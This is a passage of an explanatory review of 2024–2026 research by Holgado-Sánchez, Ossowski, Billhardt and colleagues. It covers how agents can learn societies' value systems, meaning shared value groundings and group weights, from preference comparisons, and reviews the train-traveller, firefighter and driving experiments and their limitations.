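Other researchers rank values strictly, so that a less important value counts only when the options tie on the more important one. On that view, the driver should take the city route because it is quicker, even if it saved only one second and used ten times as much fuel.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues answer that a large gain on one value can compensate for a small loss on another, as it does for the driver. This seems right for everyday choices like the driver's. Their model can also give the same results as a strict ranking when the options are few and fixed. In the route example, the city centre comes out first whenever the weight on efficiency is more than about 2.67 times the weight on sustainability. Strict ranking is more attractive when some outcomes, such as leaving a village without water, are so bad that no benefit elsewhere should outweigh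 them.

A weighted sum also cannot represent some reasonable preferences. Suppose three routes score (−1, −5), (−5, −1) and (−3.2, −3.2) for efficiency and sustainability. Someone who dislikes extremes might well choose the third, but no pair of positive weights ranks it first. With equal weights of one half, the first two routes each score −3 and the third scores −3.2. Any other weights that sum to one raise one of the first two above −3 and leave the third at −3.2.

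Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that weighted sums cannot represent every preference. A neural network could combine the scores in more complicated ways, but it would be much harder to see why an agent preferred one option. They prefer to let the weights change with the situation, so that a driver might generally favour efficiency but favour sustainability in densely populated areas.

A weighted sum also treats each value separately, whereas psychologists often describe values as related. Shalom Schwartz arranged ten types of value in a circle according to which are compatible and which conflict. In *On the relevance of value system structure for automated value-aligned decision-making* (2024), Karanik, Billhardt, Fernández and Ossowski combined the importance an agent gives to each value with a theory of how values interact, particularly Schwartz's. The 2026 model leaves out these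 relations, which makes its weights easier to interpret.

### Do people mean the same thing?

In the model, people in a society understand each value in roughly the same way and differ only in how much weight they give it. Their value systems can therefore be compared, because a weight of 0.5 on fairness applies to the same scores for everyone.

The assumption that everyone defines a value in the same way is reasonable for travel time but doubtful for fairness. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that fairness can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work. Two coworkers who care equally about fairness may prefer different rotas because one thinks everyone should work the same hours and the other thinks people who received help last month should do more now. A model with a single definition of fairness would wrongly represent one of them as caring less about it.

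The researchers acknowledge that the assumption may fail in multicultural societies. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) allow groups to have different weights, but the groups still share one grounding.

### What Ossowski and his colleagues want from AI agents

In *Autonomía basada en valores*, a chapter published in 2026 by the Spanish research foundation Funcas, Ossowski and three co-authors, including Billhardt and Fernández, explain why they think this work matters. They argue that people become less able to supervise AI agents' decisions as they hand over more sophisticated tasks, while those decisions affect their lives more.

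They see two difficulties in giving an agent such a task. People may specify the goal badly, like King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. People may also fail to say which means are off limits, because they take those limits for granted.

Billhardt and colleagues give an answer with technical, legal and ethical parts, which they illustrate with the auctioned road junctions. The technical part is designing the rules of interaction, and the legal part is a review like the one Santos and colleagues carried out. Billhardt and colleagues argue that a system can work well, comply with the law and still be unacceptable to the public.

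Billhardt and colleagues consider it evident that agents which completely ignore a society's values will find only limited acceptance. That is plausible, but they offer no evidence, and people do use products whose effects they disapprove of. Designers could take account of values in advance by consulting those affected, but Billhardt and colleagues prefer value-aware agents because these could weigh values while they run and explain their decisions in terms people understand.

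They are less sure that a driverless car should follow society's values directly. They leave the question open, but a study they describe gives a strong reason for doubt. In the Moral Machine experiment, Awad and colleagues (2018) asked people in many countries what a driverless car should do if its brakes failed and someone was bound to die. In one group of countries, which the chapter calls southern, the social status and gender of the people at risk influenced the answers. A car that followed those preferences would protect some people less because they were poor. Somebody therefore has to decide which of a society's values a car may act on, and a model that accepts any set of weights cannot make that decision.

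Billhardt and colleagues plan to study how Spain allocates school places. A national law sets the framework, and several regions have added their own rules. The results of the allocations are available under transparency legislation, so the researchers propose using them to find out which values each region's rules promote. Points for living near a school, for instance, promote different values from points for a low income.

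The results alone could mislead, because two regions with identical rules would produce different allocations if poor families in one lived much farther from the popular schools. The researchers could separate the effect of the rules from that of where people live by running the same applicants through each region's rules, and s(LAW) already expresses Madrid's admission criteria in a form that a computer can apply.

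## Learning what people value from their choices, 2024 to 2026

The numbers that a value-aware agent uses are easy to get wrong when people set them by hand. For example, the designer of a route planner would have to decide how much a litre of fuel counts against sustainability, then ask each driver for weights that suit that scale. Combining the values of a group takes even more work. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* that existing methods need each person to score how well every possible decision serves every value.

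People's choices reveal some of this information, so Ossowski and his co-authors have tried to infer the numbers from them. An early paper on route choice applied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain observed behaviour. It used synthetic data and assumed that a driver's weights never change.

A driver may care more about time on a business trip than on holiday. Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025), in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, propose a program with two parts. One part scores the options on each value in the same way for everyone. The other uses facts about the situation, such as the purpose of the trip, to determine how much weight one person gives each value. Without restrictions, the program might give a driver different weights at 9:00 and 9:01, so they suggest limiting the number of situations that can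 change the weights and, if possible, describing those situations in readable rules. They have not yet tested the design.

### Three groups of Swiss train travellers

Of the three main studies, only the first used real people's choices. Its data came from a Swiss survey in which 388 train travellers each chose between two routes nine times, giving 3,492 choices. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains.

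The learning method requires data on which route each traveller prefers overall and which route the traveller considers better for each value. The survey only contained the overall preferences, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues derived the other judgements from the routes themselves. They counted the faster route as better for time efficiency, the cheaper one as better for cost efficiency, and a route with both fewer changes and more frequent trains as better for comfort. In the 28% of cases where neither route was better on both comfort measures, they did not constrain how the program scored comfort.

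The program looks for one grounding that everyone shares and a small number of groups, each with its own weights. Three measures describe how well it does:

- Coherence is the share of judgements about single values that the learned grounding reproduces.
- Representativeness is the share of each traveller's choices that the weights of their group reproduce, averaged over all travellers.
- Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups would disagree.

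Separate weights for every traveller would fit the choices best, but would say nothing about what travellers have in common. The program therefore tries to maximise

conciseness / (1 − representativeness),

while giving priority to coherence. It puts each traveller in the group whose weights best reproduce their choices, then adjusts the weights and the grounding to fit the new groups, and repeats. Because this process can get stuck on a mediocre solution, the program keeps several solutions and sometimes changes one at random, for example by adding or removing a group.

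Adjusting the grounding and the weights together matters because a grounding can rank the routes correctly on every value and still leave no weights that fit the traveller's preferences. Suppose a traveller prefers route A to B and B to C. A is the best for time and the worst for comfort, B is the reverse, and C is in between on both. If the program scores A, B and C for time and comfort as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.3, 0.3), weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which match the preferences. If it scores C as (0.3, 0.7) instead, the order on each value stays the same, but no weights work, because preferring A to B requires more weight on time and preferring B to C requires more weight on comfort.

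The program reproduced 80.7% of choices with everyone in a single group. This fell to 75.0% when it had to learn the grounding before the weights. With three groups, it reproduced 84.5%, and any two groups disagreed on at least 43% of comparisons. These figures are averages over ten runs.

| Group | Travellers | Largest weights | Choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | comfort 0.92 | 86.5% |
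| Time | 88 | time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | cost 0.89 | 81.6% |

The groups are consistent with travellers' trip purposes and incomes, which the program never received. Business travellers made up 23% of the time group but only 9% of the whole sample. Shoppers made up 16% of the cost group, twice their overall share, and average income was lowest in that group. This is encouraging, although only about six of the 38 people in the cost group were shoppers. Each traveller reported only one trip purpose, so the data cannot show whether a person's priorities change from trip to trip.

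The researchers' formula favoured two groups, but they chose three because two groups reproduced only 81.5% of choices, hardly more than one group did.

Coherence was perfect, but the program only had to rediscover rules that the researchers had written themselves, such as "cheaper is better for cost efficiency". The result therefore doesn't show that travellers agree about what comfort means. The large weight on comfort is also hard to interpret. In the single-group test, nearly all the weight went to comfort, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect this happened because the program was free to choose scores for the unclear cases. The same may have happened with three groups, in which case "comfort" partly stands for whatever time and cost don't explain.

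They also trained a network of the same design to predict choices without using values, and it reproduced 96.4% of them. They conclude that people's preferences are more complex than a weighted sum of a few simple values. Some of the difference in accuracy may come from memorisation, since they do not mention keeping any choices aside for testing. Even so, readable weights seem to reduce accuracy substantially here.

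### Why rankings are not enough

The second study, a journal article from 2026, deals with single agents that make a series of decisions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn the grounding from comparisons and then infer each agent's weights from its behaviour.

They avoid using behaviour for both steps because it mainly reveals what an agent likes best. If a driver always takes route A when B and C are available, an observer learns that the driver prefers A to both, but not whether the driver prefers B to C. Comparisons can cover options that nobody chooses. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses such comparisons to learn rewards, and then learns behaviour that earns those rewards.

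However, a plain comparison shows which option is better but not by how much. In the earlier route example, the city-centre route scored −1.8 for efficiency and the motorway −2.1, and a driver with weights of 2 and 1 preferred the motorway. A program given only the information that the city route is quicker could just as well score the motorway −2.3. The motorway's total would then fall from −5.4 to −5.8, below the city route's −5.6, and the program would wrongly predict that the driver prefers the city route.

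Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore use graded comparisons. If two options score *a* and *b* on a value, the grade is

*y* = e<sup>*a*</sup> / (e<sup>*a*</sup> + e<sup>*b*</sup>),

where e is about 2.718. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which researchers normally use for the probability that someone prefers the first option. Here it measures how much better the first option is. A grade of 0.5 means that the two are equal. Scores of −1.8 and −2.1 give 0.574, while −1.8 and −2.3 give 0.622, so the grade tells the program which pair is right.

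They prove that if the program matches every grade, and a chain of comparisons connects all the options, its scores differ from the true ones only by a constant. Because this constant is the same for every option, it doesn't change which one scores highest.

Travellers could not say that one route is 0.574 better than another, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that people could rate each option on a numerical scale and the program could calculate the differences from those ratings. But people might spread their ratings more widely for fuel than for time. The weights the program infers later could compensate for this, but they would no longer show directly how much someone cares about each value.

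### Inferring weights from behaviour

In the second step, the program first guesses the agent's weights and works out the policy they would produce. It compares how often this policy and the agent take each action in each situation, then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

The first test was a simulated fire in a high-rise building, with 400 possible situations and five actions. The two values were professionalism, meaning good firefighting practice, and proximity, meaning saving lives above all else. Evacuating people always scores well for proximity but scores worse for professionalism as the fire grows. The program learned the grounding from 10,000 graded comparisons and then inferred the weights that six simulated firefighters gave the two values. It recovered every weight to within 0.002 and, for each firefighter, predicted more than 99% of preferences between random pairs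 of action sequences.

The second test used 714 road segments from a map of Shanghai, scored on three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. These scores came directly from each road's fuel use, discomfort and travel time, so the program learned them almost perfectly. The policies it inferred for ten simulated drivers gave the same routes as the drivers' original policies, apart from ties, and the program predicted at least 95% of the drivers' preferences between random routes.

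The program was less successful at finding the weights themselves. One driver had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, and the program inferred 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. It gave a positive weight to saving fuel for a driver who didn't care about it. In this network, cars also tend to use more fuel on slow roads, so a driver who only wants to save time behaves much like one who also wants to save fuel. If fuel use were exactly proportional to time, the program could not distinguish these two drivers by their choice of routes, however many it observed.

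Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that the routes chosen with the inferred weights score almost the same as the original ones. That may be enough to predict trips on the same roads, but explicit weights are also meant to show what a person values, and these do so inaccurately. The error also affects some predictions. This driver had the lowest accuracy of the ten, 95.0%, so although the two sets of weights pick the same best routes, they disagree on one in twenty comparisons between random routes. If a hybrid car used little fuel in slow traffic, fuel use would be less closely linked to travel time, and an agent with the inferred weights might choose slow routes that the driver would reject.

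The program also had the advantage of receiving each simulated agent's full policy from the researchers. An observer of real drivers sees only some of their trips and would have to estimate the rest.

### Learning for groups while acting

The third study combined the groups from the train study with decisions made over time. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, this time including Peter Vamplew and Richard Dazeley from two Australian universities, presented it at a conference on autonomous agents in May 2026.

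Rewards that fit a fixed set of comparisons can fail once a program starts pursuing them, because it may reach situations that none of the comparisons covered. When the researchers applied the train study's method to the simulated firefighters, it reproduced 91.5% of preferences in a separate test set, but the resulting policies performed very badly. The new method therefore keeps asking for comparisons as it learns:

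1. The program acts in the simulation, using the weights of one group at a time, and records what happens.
2. At regular intervals it shows pairs of recorded sequences to randomly chosen agents, which judge which sequence is better for each value and which they prefer overall.
3. It moves agents to the groups that fit them best and updates the weights and the shared grounding.
4. It improves its policy using the updated rewards, then acts again.

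The policy takes a set of weights as an input, so one network can produce different behaviour for each group.

In the firefighter test, the program ran for 200,000 steps and asked 11 of the 15 agents to judge 300 pairs every 500 steps, for a total of about 1.3 million judged pairs, or an average of 88,000 per agent. People could not answer instantly as simulated agents can, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that real applications will need to ask far fewer questions.

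The 15 firefighters had five value systems among them. A second test used 28 agents with 14 value systems for how a car should cross a grid of roads. Their values were achievement (reaching the destination), safety (respecting pedestrians) and comfort (avoiding bumps).

For comparison, the researchers used PbMORL, a 2024 method by Mu, Luan and Jia that learns a policy for any set of weights but does not look for groups. To form groups, they matched each agent to the best-fitting weights from an evenly spaced range. In the table, coverage measures how much of the range of good trade-offs between values the groups' policies reach. The largest loss is the most that any agent, whatever its weights, could lose by having to use one of those policies instead of the best possible policy for its weights.

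| Measure | Firefighters: new method | Firefighters: PbMORL | Car: new method | Car: PbMORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness (higher is better) | 0.968 | 0.922 | 0.908 | 0.890 |
| Conciseness (higher is better) | 0.049 | 0.067 | 0.044 | 0.031 |
| Coverage (higher is better) | 38.83 | 31.39 | 1.175 | 1.191 |
| Largest loss (lower is better) | 0.174 | 1.240 | 1.522 | 1.784 |

The new method did clearly better in the firefighter test, finding four groups in eight of the ten runs and five in the other two, while PbMORL typically found only two. The results were closer in the car test, where PbMORL had slightly better coverage. PbMORL also did slightly better on coverage and largest loss when the researchers counted all the policies each method had considered, not just those it assigned to groups. The new method learned the meaning of the values more accurately in both tests, most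 noticeably for safety, where its coherence was 0.883 against 0.750.

Neither method reliably found optimal policies, meaning those where no other policy does better on one value without doing worse on another. In the firefighter test, 47.1% of the new method's group policies were optimal, compared with 40.8% for PbMORL, though most of the others came close. Sometimes two groups with different weights behaved identically.

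The researchers could measure these failures because they had created the agents and knew the right answers, which nobody knows for real people. But every simulated agent in the two 2026 studies chose using a weighted sum, and all agents in a society scored the values the same way. The tests can therefore show whether the algorithms work when the model's assumptions hold, but not whether those assumptions hold for people.

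### The same problem in language models

Developers of language models also learn from comparisons, usually by asking people which of two answers they prefer. A single reward learned from everyone's comparisons cannot represent people who want different things. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues, addresses this by grouping people by their preferences and training one model to serve all the groups. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adapted its grouping procedure in the train study, but went on to learn separate behaviour for each group.

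Other researchers represent each user by a list of numbers that the model learns. According to Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, such a model needs less data to adapt to a new user than their own method does. But nobody can tell from the numbers what the user cares about, whereas a weight of 0.7 on safety is easy to understand, provided the program has inferred it correctly.

None of the three studies involved a language model. To use their approach with one, developers would have to choose a list of values and then collect a separate judgement on each value for every pair of answers, whereas ordinary training needs only one overall preference per pair.
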